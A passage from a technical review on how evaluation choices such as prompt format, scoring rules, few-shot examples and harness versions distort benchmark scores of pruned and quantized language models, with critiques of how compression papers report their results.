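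Part of the reason is that researchers usually compress open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the smaller models' scores still have room to rise or fall. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 53.4% on ARC-Challenge, 74.3% on WinoGrande and 78.9% on HellaSwag. The tests also take little compute and work on base models. Xu and colleagues prefer zero-shot tests because these measure basic knowledge and ability without also measuring how well a model learns from examples in the prompt.

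Researchers also keep using the old benchmarks partly out of habit, which has some justification. They have to show that a new method beats SparseGPT or Wanda, and results are easier to compare when papers use the same tests. Xu and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B and a pruning ratio of 50% because earlier pruning papers had made similar choices, and the same reasoning favours the old benchmarks. Even Chizhov and colleagues, who list many faults in HellaSwag, allow that it may still give a useful engineering signal alongside other tests.

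A benchmark can be too hard to show much about compression, because a model that already scores near chance has little accuracy left to lose. Most models of 2024 scored near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions in Hugging Face's new leaderboard. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 4.92 out of 100 after normalization.

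## Experiments that change the prompt, the examples or the scoring code

Evaluations on the same benchmark use the same questions, but their prompts, solved examples and scoring code differ. Several groups have measured the effect of these differences by keeping the model and the questions fixed and changing only the procedure. Most of them wanted to know whether the scores of different models are comparable. For compression, the narrower question is whether a change of procedure shifts the scores of the dense model and its compressed copy by the same amount.

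### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, scored much lower on MMLU there than in its own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the scoring code. The leaderboard ran the harness, while LLaMA's developers had adapted the code that MMLU's makers published. HELM, Stanford University's evaluation software, had a third version of the code.

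All three versions put five solved examples before the question and list the options as A to D. One question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's reputation. The right answer is A, "It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism", and option D is the shorter "It reduced global use of the US dollar". The prompts are almost identical, except that the harness left out an opening line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:". The scoring differs much more:

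- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:" and ignores all other words.
- HELM has the model write its answer, so the letter A has to beat every other token in the vocabulary.
- The harness, as of January 2023, compared the log-likelihoods of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" a model gives the word "It" a probability of 0.40, the letter A 0.25, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05. The original code marks the item right because A is the most likely of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would write "It". The old harness adds the log-likelihoods of each letter and the option text after it. If the text has a log-likelihood of −14 for A, −9 for D and below −14 for B and C, the totals are −15.4 for A and −12.0 for D, so without a length correction the old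 harness picks D.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
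| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Falcon-40B scores higher than LLaMA-65B only with the old harness. The old harness also narrowed LLaMA-13B's lead over LLaMA-7B to 3.5 points, from 12 with the original code. If compression had reduced the 13B model to the level of the 7B model, the measured loss would have been more than three times as large with the original code as with the old harness.

The harness's developers then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the whole leaderboard. Harness scores for MMLU from before the rewrite are not comparable with later ones.

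Smaller differences remain even when everyone uses letters. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested 25 models with standardized prompts and compared the results with the developers' published scores. For 16 of the 17 open-weight models, the two scores were within 2 points of each other. The exception, Mistral 7B, scored 3.5 points lower than its developers had reported. All eight closed models also scored lower, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. If a compression paper takes the dense model's score from its developers and measures only the compressed model, the error in its reported loss can therefore be as large as the loss itself.

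Evaluators also disagree about how to average MMLU scores. The harness averages over questions, while *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, averages over subjects. *OLMES* reports that the choice usually makes little difference, but Biderman and colleagues consider it important. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how unevenly a model performs across subjects. For a compressed model, it depends on which subjects lose accuracy. A loss of 10 points only in professional law lowers the average over questions by 1.1 points and the average over subjects by 0.2.

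### Cloze and lettered prompts

The largest effects come from the choice between the cloze format, which scores each option's text, and the lettered format, which scores only the option's letter. Biderman and colleagues tested five base models in both formats without solved examples. For MMLU, they compared the lettered format with the hybrid one.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, lettered | MMLU, hybrid | MMLU, lettered |
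|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

Switching from the cloze format to the lettered format raises Mistral-7B's score on ARC-Challenge by 22 points but lowers GPT-NeoX-20B's to chance. On ARC-Easy, GPT-NeoX-20B scores 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the lettered format. Biderman and colleagues looked at the model's output and concluded that it fails to follow the lettered format. They add that if this format had been customary when EleutherAI trained the model on its own text collection, the Pile, people could easily have decided that the Pile was worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

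Gu and colleagues found the same split among 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When answering with a letter, the eight weakest models scored near chance on ARC-Challenge, but they scored clearly above chance in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. The cloze format lowers strong models' scores because the prompt doesn't list the options together. It also can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

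Answering by letter seems to be a separate skill that models pick up rather suddenly. Gu and colleagues tracked the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its lettered MMLU score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score rose from early on. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, saw a similar jump at about 800 billion tokens in a 13-billion-parameter model. They also trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. After 210 billion tokens, the ten averaged 25.9% with letters, which is chance level, and 37.5% in the cloze format. If training can add this skill suddenly, compression might also remove it while leaving much of the knowledge in place. The lettered score would then collapse, while the cloze score would fall only modestly.

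The prompt format can also hide a difference between models. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used the cloze format, the models scored 59.4% and 60.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. In Meta's tests, where the models answered with a letter, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points. Both sources used 25 solved examples, so the label "25-shot ARC-Challenge" fits both sets of results.

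Within the cloze format, the length correction also affects scores. Gu and colleagues tried four rules on every model. Dividing by the number of characters gave the highest HellaSwag score for all 15 models, while the mutual-information rule was best on ARC-Challenge for two thirds of them. On BoolQ, dividing by characters gives some models a slightly higher score, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". If the log-likelihoods are −1.2 for "yes" and −1.0 for "no", the uncorrected answer is "no". Dividing by 3 and 2 letters gives −0.4 and −0.5, which changes the answer to "yes".

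The lettered format has its own weakness, since models prefer certain letters and positions. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on MMLU and moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama 2 7B normally scored 41.8%, but it scored 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. The much stronger Yi-34B varied less, between 66.2% and 78.1%. Changing the order of the options, the symbols that label them or the scoring method moved some models by up to eight places in the ranking. Small changes of wording, such as replacing "Answer:" with "Correct Answer:", hardly affected the ranking.

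### Solved examples and chat templates

Evaluators choose the number of solved examples by convention. MMLU comes with a fixed set of five, which most evaluators use. The Open LLM Leaderboard used 25 examples for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande, while HELM used none for HellaSwag. According to *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models for Spanish and related languages, the OLMo team tests mainly without examples and Google's Gemini team uses 0 to 10. Some compression papers add few-shot results to their usual zero-shot ones.

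A base model is trained only to continue text, so the prompt has to indicate what kind of continuation is wanted. Solved examples show that a short answer, or a single letter, comes after "Answer:". In the published ARC-Challenge scores that Gu and colleagues collected, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% with 25 examples and 49.4% with none, both in the cloze format with a length correction. Llama 2 7B scored 53.1% and 45.9%, respectively. Different groups ran these tests, so other details of the setup may account for part of the gap. Gu and colleagues chose five examples because earlier analyses had found little benefit from more.

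They also checked how much the choice of examples matters by replacing three of the five examples, changing some of the wording, or doing both, for five models on three benchmarks. The average over the four versions was never more than 1.4 points from the original score, which they take as a sign of stability. Single versions varied more. Llama 3 8B scored between 80.7% and 82.8% on PIQA, and Llama 2 7B between 55.2% and 57.8% on the science test OpenBookQA. Two points matter little when comparing a 7B model with a 70B one, but they can be the entire difference between a dense model and its 4-bit copy, so those two need to be tested with the same examples and wording.

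The number of examples can change scores much more when models write out their answers. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, for five models on 200 items each. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 without examples, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest without examples (0.91) and lowest with two (0.64). With 200 items, chance can explain differences of a few hundredths, but not 0.3. Some of the change may come from answers that the software failed to read, which log-likelihood scoring avoids.

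Alzahrani and colleagues report another large effect, but it probably comes from comparing scores on different sets of questions. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, is listed at 56.8% normally and at 36.7% to 41.7% when the correct answers in all five examples had the same letter. The higher figure appears to cover all of MMLU and the lower ones only three hard subjects. Phi-2 scored about 37.6% on those three subjects without any examples, so there may have been no drop. In their other tests, using example questions that were trivially easy or from the wrong subject changed the ranking only slightly, which suggests that the content of the examples matters little.

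Examples can also affect a dense model and its compressed copy differently, and a single solved example can narrow a pruned model's measured loss.

Developers train chat models on dialogues in which special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. Evaluators must therefore also choose whether to wrap a prompt in these markers, known as a chat template. Mai and Liang could not give every model the same prompt, because Claude 2's interface rejected prompts without the dialogue format and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. Templates can also introduce bugs. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the harness put the answers to the solved examples in the user's turns instead of the model's. Sutawika and colleagues corrected this in the May 2026 release.

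### Why the harness version matters

That release lists many such repairs, including one to a function that returned an arbitrary score instead of the median. None of the listed task corrections concerns ARC, BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande, LAMBADA, MMLU or HellaSwag, so they should not have changed the scores that compression papers usually report. The 2023 rewrite of MMLU shows that the common benchmarks can change too.

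The harness also changes for reasons other than bugs. Biderman and colleagues set its defaults mainly by convention. They use the procedure that model developers agree on. If there is none, they use the official code from the benchmark's makers, and if that is also missing, they follow common practice among evaluators. When developers moved from cloze to lettered prompts for ARC-Challenge, scores from cloze prompts stopped matching the ones they reported. Some people also fine-tune their models to fit the leaderboard's format, including the separators that a particular harness version puts between parts of the prompt. Such a model could score lower under a new version even though its weights are the same.

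### When a procedural error survives the comparison

A compression study usually runs the dense model and the compressed copy through the same version with the same prompt. Much of the trouble described so far then affects both scores. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out when this protects the comparison. Their formula applies to any yes-or-no outcome. Take the outcome to be that a model knows the answer to a question, and let π be the share of questions for which this is true. The test marks a known answer right with probability s, and an unknown one wrong with probability c. The measured score is

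m = s·π + (1 − c)·(1 − π)

With f for the dense model at 16 bits and q for the quantized copy, the measured change is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f)·π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

If s and c are the same for both models, only the first term remains. That term is the true change multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, provided the test does better than chance. Shared errors can therefore shrink the measured change but can't create or reverse one. The other two terms appear when the test's errors depend on compression.

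In an invented example, a test marks 90% of known answers right, and 25% of unknown ones through lucky guesses, so s = 0.9 and c = 0.75. If quantization lowers the share of known answers from 60% to 56%, the score falls from 64.0% to 61.4%, which is 2.6 points instead of the true 4. If quantization removes no knowledge but makes the model worse at answering with letters, so that s drops to 0.85, the score falls by 3 points, and a reader would mistake this for lost knowledge. If knowledge falls to 56% but s rises to 0.97, the score goes up by 1.3 points.

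### Eight small quantized models

Abbas and colleagues tested how often this happens in eight instruction-tuned models from five families, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They ran each model at 16 bits and with two quantizers built into Hugging Face's Transformers library. LLM.int8() rounds weights and activations to 8 bits, except for a few unusually large features. NF4 stores the weights in 4 bits and computes in 16. Every comparison used the same items for both versions of a model.

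For multiple choice, they scored ARC-Easy and three tests of trustworthiness. HaluEval asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and BBQ looks for social bias. One result on HaluEval shows the problem at its worst. It is the change in accuracy when NF4 quantizes SmolLM2-1.7B, on the same 2,000 items each time:

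| Scoring rule | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| Cloze, average log-probability per token | +9.8 points |
| Cloze, plain sum | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Lettered, options in the published order | −13.6 points |
| Lettered, average of both orders | −7.3 points |

A researcher could thus report that quantization made this model better, worse or no different.

This is partly because such small models often answer by position. HaluEval's published order always puts the correct answer first. In the lettered format, the 16-bit SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% in the reverse order, so it almost always chose the first option, regardless of the option's content. NF4 significantly changed how often all eight models chose the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three. On ARC-Easy, the rate for SmolLM2-360M rose by 59.5 points. In the lettered format, such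 a shift shows up as a change in accuracy.

Abbas and colleagues compared the formats more generally using 64 changes, one for each combination of eight models, two quantizers and four sets of items. The changes in one format had almost no relation to those in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.10. If both formats measured the same effect, the models that lost most in one should also have lost most in the other.

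Noise alone would keep the correlation below 1, since most of the changes were small. Splitting the items into random halves 1,000 times and comparing the changes on the two halves gave a reliability of 0.70 for cloze scoring and 0.84 for lettered scoring. Two noisy measurements of the same thing can correlate at most at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.70 × 0.84) ≈ 0.77, far above the observed 0.10. By contrast, two cloze scoring rules, the average and the plain sum, correlated at 0.60, close to their ceiling of 0.62.

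Of the 18 changes that were significant in at least one format, only 6 were significant in both, 3 in the same direction and 3 in opposite directions. Position preference does not fully explain this disagreement. When Abbas and colleagues rotated the options through every position and averaged the results, the correlation with cloze scoring was still only 0.13.

This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.92 that Madaan and colleagues found between cloze and lettered MMLU scores across 70 models. They correlated the scores themselves, for models that ranged from half a billion to 236 billion parameters, and almost any sensible test ranks strong models above weak ones over such a range. Abbas and colleagues correlated small changes within each model, which removes the differences in overall ability between models. A format can therefore rank models well and still be a poor measure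 of how quantization changed one of them.

The cloze results were not very robust either. Ten changes were significant when the score was the average log-probability per token, but only one stayed significant in the same direction under both the plain sum and the mutual-information rule. That change was a 3.9-point loss for Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC-Easy at 4 bits, which was not found with either lettered order.

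Abbas and colleagues used BoolQ to study calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and their results include a clear case of a misleading accuracy loss. NF4 quantization lowered SmolLM2-135M's accuracy on BoolQ by 10.7 points, but the model could hardly tell "yes" questions from "no" questions even before quantization. Quantization instead changed how often it answered "yes", from 58% of the time to 19%, although 62% of the correct answers are "yes". If its answers were unrelated to the questions, this shift alone would lower the expected accuracy from 52% to 43%, which is most of the measured loss. The model's calibration error rose by 0.154, the largest rise in the study, but after Abbas and colleagues removed the shift towards "no", the error was 0.031 lower than before quantization.

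Evaluation software scores several items at once in a batch, and with LLM.int8() the answer to one item can depend on the others in its batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the 8-bit models' choices on HaluEval and at most 0.6% of the 16-bit models' choices. In two of the six models tested, rearranging changed more answers than quantization had. Just padding the items to equal length changed 2.2% to 5.6%. Rounding activations to 8 bits causes this by turning tiny numerical differences into different answers. NF4, which does not round activations, was almost unaffected. The harness's May 2026 release changed how it stores batch sizes between scoring runs. This should make little difference to a 16-bit model but could change individual answers from an 8-bit one.

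For refusals, Abbas and colleagues gave the models 520 harmful requests and searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Two people labelled 100 replies as a check. The first phrase detector found only a third of the refusals in the harmful-request sample, partly because one model family writes "can't" with a curly apostrophe. A corrected detector found 80% and showed a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After adjustment for its errors using the human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points. The direction of the change was the same with every method, but its size depended on the detector. The adjustment assumes that the detector errs equally often at both precisions within each group of similar replies, and 100 labelled replies are too few to check that.

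Abbas and colleagues tested only models below 2 billion parameters, with two quantizers and one lettered template. They did not test GPTQ, AWQ or pruning. A dense 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 or later handles lettered options well, so gentle quantization may well produce much smaller disagreements. Heavy pruning could still weaken such a model until it chooses answers mainly by their position. The interaction is therefore most likely in the models that compression damages most.

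### What a report has to state

Biderman and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Abbas and colleagues all publish advice on reporting, and most of it agrees. Gu and colleagues score each model in both the lettered and cloze formats and keep the better result. This is fair when the models are unrelated, but a compression study that did the same could compare a dense model's lettered score with its compressed copy's cloze score. The gap would then mix the loss of knowledge with the change of format. Reporting both formats separately for both models is safer. Abbas and colleagues advise cloze scoring for small models, under more than one length correction. For models that use letters well, that would leave out their best format.

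To let someone else repeat a comparison, a paper needs to give:

- the software and its exact version, with the configuration file of each task
- the split and the number of questions, and how the authors drew the sample if they did not use all of them
- the complete prompt, including any instruction, chat template or special token at the start
- the number of solved examples, which ones they were and in what order
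- the format (cloze, lettered or hybrid), and for cloze scoring the length correction
- for MMLU, whether the average runs over questions or over subjects
- the numerical precision of the dense model, since evaluators sometimes load a model in 8 bits to save memory and so quantize their own baseline
- the batch size, the padding and the hardware, above all when activations have 8 bits
- the raw log-likelihood of every option for every question, for both models

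The raw log-likelihoods are the most useful results to report. Unlike the final accuracy alone, they let a reader apply any other length correction without rerunning the models and see which answers changed.

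## Scores reported in papers that introduce compression methods

Most published scores for compressed models come from the people who invented the compression method. They choose the benchmarks, run the rival methods or copy previously reported results for them, and put all the scores in one table, usually with an average in the last column. They often use that average to claim that their method is better.

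### Different averages under one name

Frantar and colleagues built the zero-shot tests for GPTQ on the harness, and Frantar and Alistarh reused that code for SparseGPT, averaging five tasks. Later in 2023, Sun and colleagues averaged seven tasks for Wanda, only two of which were among SparseGPT's five. LLM-Pruner, a structured method from the same year, used a different set of seven. *SlimLLM* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adopted LLM-Pruner's set, while *Compresso* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced one task in it. *Beyond Size* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023) averaged six tasks for GBLM-Pruner, which adds gradients (how much the model's error changes with each weight) to Wanda's score. Mingjie Sun, the first author of the Wanda paper, also co-authored *Beyond Size* and the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, which averaged eight tasks.

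Three of the tasks are new in this section. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In StoryCloze, it chooses between two endings to a short story. SciQ consists of science questions. All the averages below are zero-shot.

| Method or study | Tasks in the average | Length correction | Average of the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | LAMBADA, PIQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, StoryCloze | unclear | 70.29 (OPT-175B) |
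| Wanda | BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | no | 59.99 (LLaMA-7B) |
| Compresso | StoryCloze, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | no | 62.19 (LLaMA-7B) |
| LLM-Pruner, SlimLLM | BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA | yes | 63.25 (LLaMA-7B) |
| GBLM-Pruner | BoolQ, RTE, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA | yes | 67.47 (LLaMA-7B) |
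| Xu and colleagues | WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, BoolQ, OpenBookQA | mostly | 74.0 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

Four of these rows describe the same uncompressed LLaMA-7B, and its average ranges from 59.99 to 67.47.

The tables don't label their columns acc or acc_norm, but the dense scores make it fairly clear which metric each paper used. LLaMA-7B scores 57.0% on HellaSwag in the Compresso paper, 73.0% in *SlimLLM* and 76.2% in *Beyond Size*. On OpenBookQA it scores 34.2%, 42.4% and 44.4%. Length normalization is probably the only difference that would change both scores that much. For Wanda, the average alone is enough to identify the metric. The mean of six dense scores from the Compresso paper and the RTE score from Das and colleagues is 59.98, almost exactly the 59.99 that Sun and colleagues published.

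The length correction doesn't explain all the differences between papers. The harness needs none for WinoGrande, yet LLaMA-7B scores 67.0% on it in *SlimLLM* and about 70% in the other two papers. In the Compresso paper, Guo and colleagues warn that LLM-Pruner's metrics differ from those of other compression work and that the harness version affects the scores. They reran LLM-Pruner with what they call the latest version but don't give its number. Xu and colleagues cite the harness by a 2021 reference, which is unlikely to identify the version they ran for a 2026 paper. Perplexities also differ between papers. The dense LLaMA-7B has a WikiText-2 perplexity of 5.68 in the Wanda paper and 12.62 in *SlimLLM*, probably because the text windows had different lengths.

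Copying a competing method's score from another paper is therefore risky. LLaMA-7B, cut to 5.4 billion parameters with LLM-Pruner and then fine-tuned, averages 59.14 in the Compresso paper and 59.23 in *SlimLLM*. These averages are close only by coincidence, because they cover different tasks and metrics. The compressed model scores 3.1 points below the dense model in the Compresso paper and 4.0 points below it in *SlimLLM*.

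### Large gaps and small leads

Some gaps in these tables are so large that such details hardly matter. OPT-175B averaged 31.1% after magnitude pruning removed half of its weights, and 70.5% after SparseGPT did. Sun and colleagues pruned seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with both Wanda and SparseGPT. With each method, the 2:4 pattern scored lower than unstructured 50% sparsity on all seven models, by 2.9 to 7.5 points for Wanda.

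The leads among the better methods are much smaller:

| Comparison | Model and share removed | Lead in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda over SparseGPT | LLaMA-7B, 50% | −0.73 |
| | LLaMA-13B, 50% | +0.72 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B, 50% | 0.00 |
| SlimLLM over LoRAP | LLaMA-7B, 20% | +0.69 |
| | LLaMA-7B, 20%, fine-tuned | +0.71 |
| | LLaMA-7B, 50% | +2.85 |
| | LLaMA-7B, 50%, fine-tuned | +0.99 |
| | LLaMA-2-7B, 50%, fine-tuned | −0.29 |
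| GBLM-Pruner over Wanda | LLaMA-7B, 50% | +1.90 |
| | LLaMA-13B, 50% | +0.20 |
| | LLaMA-30B, 50% | +0.33 |
| | LLaMA-2-13B, 50% | +0.12 |
| | Qwen3-14B, 50% | +0.30 |

Sun and colleagues claim only that Wanda is competitive with SparseGPT and far faster to run, and their numbers support that. The other two papers claim that their methods are better than the alternatives.

SlimLLM removes channels and attention heads (parallel units that relate the tokens of a text to one another). LoRAP, its closest competitor, also removes channels but replaces the attention weights with products of smaller matrices. At 20% pruning, SlimLLM's average score is 0.69 points higher, mostly because of ARC-Easy, where it scores 64.5% and LoRAP scores 60.6%. On the other six tasks, SlimLLM's average lead is 0.16 points, and LoRAP scores higher on three.

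GBLM-Pruner's lead on LLaMA-30B depends even more on one task, RTE, which contributes 0.30 of the 0.33 points. RTE has only 277 questions, and the model pruned with GBLM-Pruner answered five more of them correctly than the model pruned with Wanda. Das and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks show no consistent trend and rely on the average instead. But the average weights all six tasks equally, so each RTE question counts about 36 times as much as a HellaSwag question.

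The current version of *Beyond Size* also covers newer models and harder tests. On Qwen3-14B, GBLM-Pruner leads Wanda by 1.27 points in an average of five knowledge, science and mathematics tests. GPQA-Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA with 198 four-option questions, accounts for 0.91 points of that lead. The dense Qwen3-14B scores 23.2% on it, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the copy pruned with SparseGPT scores 31.8%. Removing half of a model's weights is unlikely to improve its knowledge of graduate-level science, so differences on this test are weak evidence of which method preserves more of the model's ability.

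One task can also hide a loss. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B got better at LAMBADA as they made the sparsity pattern stricter:

| OPT-175B | LAMBADA | Average of five tasks | Average without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75.6 | 70.3 | 69.0 |
| 50% unstructured | 78.5 | 70.5 | 68.5 |
| 4:8 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| 2:4 | 80.9 | 69.1 | 66.2 |

The 2:4 model loses 1.2 points with LAMBADA included and 2.8 without it. Frantar and Alistarh treat the LAMBADA result as noise that averages out over many tasks. But five tasks are few for noise to average out, and LAMBADA has more than 5,000 items, so a steady rise of over five points looks more like a real effect specific to this task. In *SlimLLM*, LLaMA-13B's BoolQ score similarly rises from 68.5% to 74.1% after the model loses 20% of its parameters. The model's average score falls by 0.8 points with BoolQ included and 1.8 without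 it.

### Choices that favour the new method

The inventors of a method can adjust its settings until it works well, and they rarely put the same effort into its rivals. *SlimLLM* gives an unusually clear view of this. Guo and colleagues publish the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B at 50% pruning for different amounts of calibration data:

| Calibration samples | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
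| Average accuracy | 46.50 | 49.14 | 47.89 | 45.06 | 50.10 | 49.31 |

The main table in SlimLLM reports an average score of 50.10, obtained with the chosen settings of 32 samples and α = 7. The α setting controls how unevenly the method prunes the layers. SlimLLM would have scored below LoRAP's 47.25 with 16 samples, or with α = 10, which lowers the average to 46.86.

Perplexity was best at the same two settings, so the choice doesn't depend on the benchmark average alone. But the accuracies vary so irregularly that part of the 50.10 may be due to luck, such as which text passages the sample happened to contain. Repeating the run with other passages would show how much. Guo and colleagues repeated their speed measurements 20 times but give each accuracy as a single number. Sun and colleagues and Das and colleagues each tried five calibration samples and found that perplexity barely changed,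 but neither group reports the corresponding spread in accuracy for these tests.

Differences in fine-tuning may also make comparisons unfair. After 50% pruning and fine-tuning, LoRAP scores 0.3 points higher than SlimLLM on LLaMA-2-7B, which Guo and colleagues attribute mainly to their inability to match LoRAP's fine-tuning. They may well be right, but unequal fine-tuning could also explain part of SlimLLM's 0.7-point lead on the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B.

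Compresso learns which parts of a model to remove while training small add-on weights on 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. During training, a paragraph at the start of the prompt says that the model is being pruned and encourages it to cooperate. The pruned model gets the same paragraph during testing. At 5.4 billion parameters, it averages 60.09 on the common-sense tasks, compared with 59.14 for LLM-Pruner. Without the paragraph at test time, Compresso's average drops to 56.07, and it also scores below LLM-Pruner at the two smaller sizes.

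The comparison therefore doesn't isolate how well each method chooses what to remove. That doesn't invalidate the result, since a model trained with a certain opening paragraph will naturally do worse without it, and users could include the paragraph too. The training data also affect the score. When Guo and colleagues trained Compresso on C4 web text instead, it averaged 56.41, again below LLM-Pruner.

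Compresso's 5.4-billion-parameter model scores 79.1% on BoolQ, higher than the dense LLaMA-7B's 75.2%. In the Compresso paper, Guo and colleagues suggest that LLaMA has a lot of redundancy for reading comprehension. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model was trained to follow instructions and the dense model was not. A dense model with the same training would have been the right baseline for measuring how pruning affected accuracy.

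### MMLU scores near the guessing floor

The Compresso paper also reports MMLU scores with five solved examples in the prompt, using a different program, InstructEval. The dense LLaMA-7B scored 36.8%, only 11.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The last two columns give Compresso's scores as a share of the dense score and as a share of the dense model's lead over 25%.

| Parameters left | LLM-Pruner | Compresso | Share of dense score | Share of lead over guessing |
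|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 billion | 24.9% | 31.9% | 87% | 58% |
| 5.0 billion | 23.2% | 27.7% | 75% | 23% |
| 4.5 billion | 23.9% | 25.9% | 70% | 8% |

Guo and colleagues write that the largest of their three models retains 87% of LLaMA-7B's capability on MMLU. By that measure, a model that guessed every answer would retain 68%. The largest model kept a little over half of LLaMA-7B's margin above guessing, and the smallest kept almost none of it.

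LLM-Pruner's three scores cannot be ranked. The 4.5-billion-parameter model scores higher than the 5-billion one, but both are slightly below 25%, and a model that mostly picks one letter can easily score a point or two above or below 25%, depending on how often that letter is correct. Compresso's 2.1-point lead at the smallest size is therefore little evidence of a difference, because LLM-Pruner is at chance level and Compresso is barely above it. Compresso's 7-point lead at the largest size is evidence that it preserved something LLM-Pruner lost.

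At 5.4 billion parameters, LLM-Pruner lost 3 points on the common-sense average and 12 on MMLU. The pruned model may have lost factual knowledge, or it may only have lost the ability to answer by letter. A cloze version of MMLU would have helped to separate the two. The BoolQ results are also hard to interpret, since LLM-Pruner scored between 62.7% and 63.5% at all three sizes and always answering "yes" gives about 62%.

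### Pruning compared with training from scratch

Xu and colleagues introduce no method of their own, so they had less reason to favour one. They also compare against a model of the same small size that was never pruned, a baseline that method papers usually leave out.

Xu and colleagues trained a parent model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then removed half of its parameters with six methods, two of them in both unstructured and 2:4 form, and trained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. They compared each pruned model with two models of the same shape that started from random weights. They trained one on the same 50 billion tokens and the other on all 250 billion tokens used to train the parent and the pruned model. For Wanda and SparseGPT, the comparison models also kept the pruned model's zeros in place. They tried five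 learning rates for every experiment, so the comparison models got the same tuning as the pruned models.

Average accuracy on the eight zero-shot tasks was as follows:

| Method | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
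| Wanda, 2:4 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| Wanda, unstructured | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT, unstructured | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

When pruned and randomly initialized models were both trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned models scored higher in all eight cases, by 3.7 to 8.8 points. This is strong evidence that pruned weights are a better starting point than random ones. The advantage nearly vanishes at the highest pruning ratio only when layers are removed, although the abstract doesn't mention this restriction. With about 81% of the parameters removed, Minitron-depth was 0.2 points behind the model it was compared with, while Minitron-width was 5.1 points ahead.

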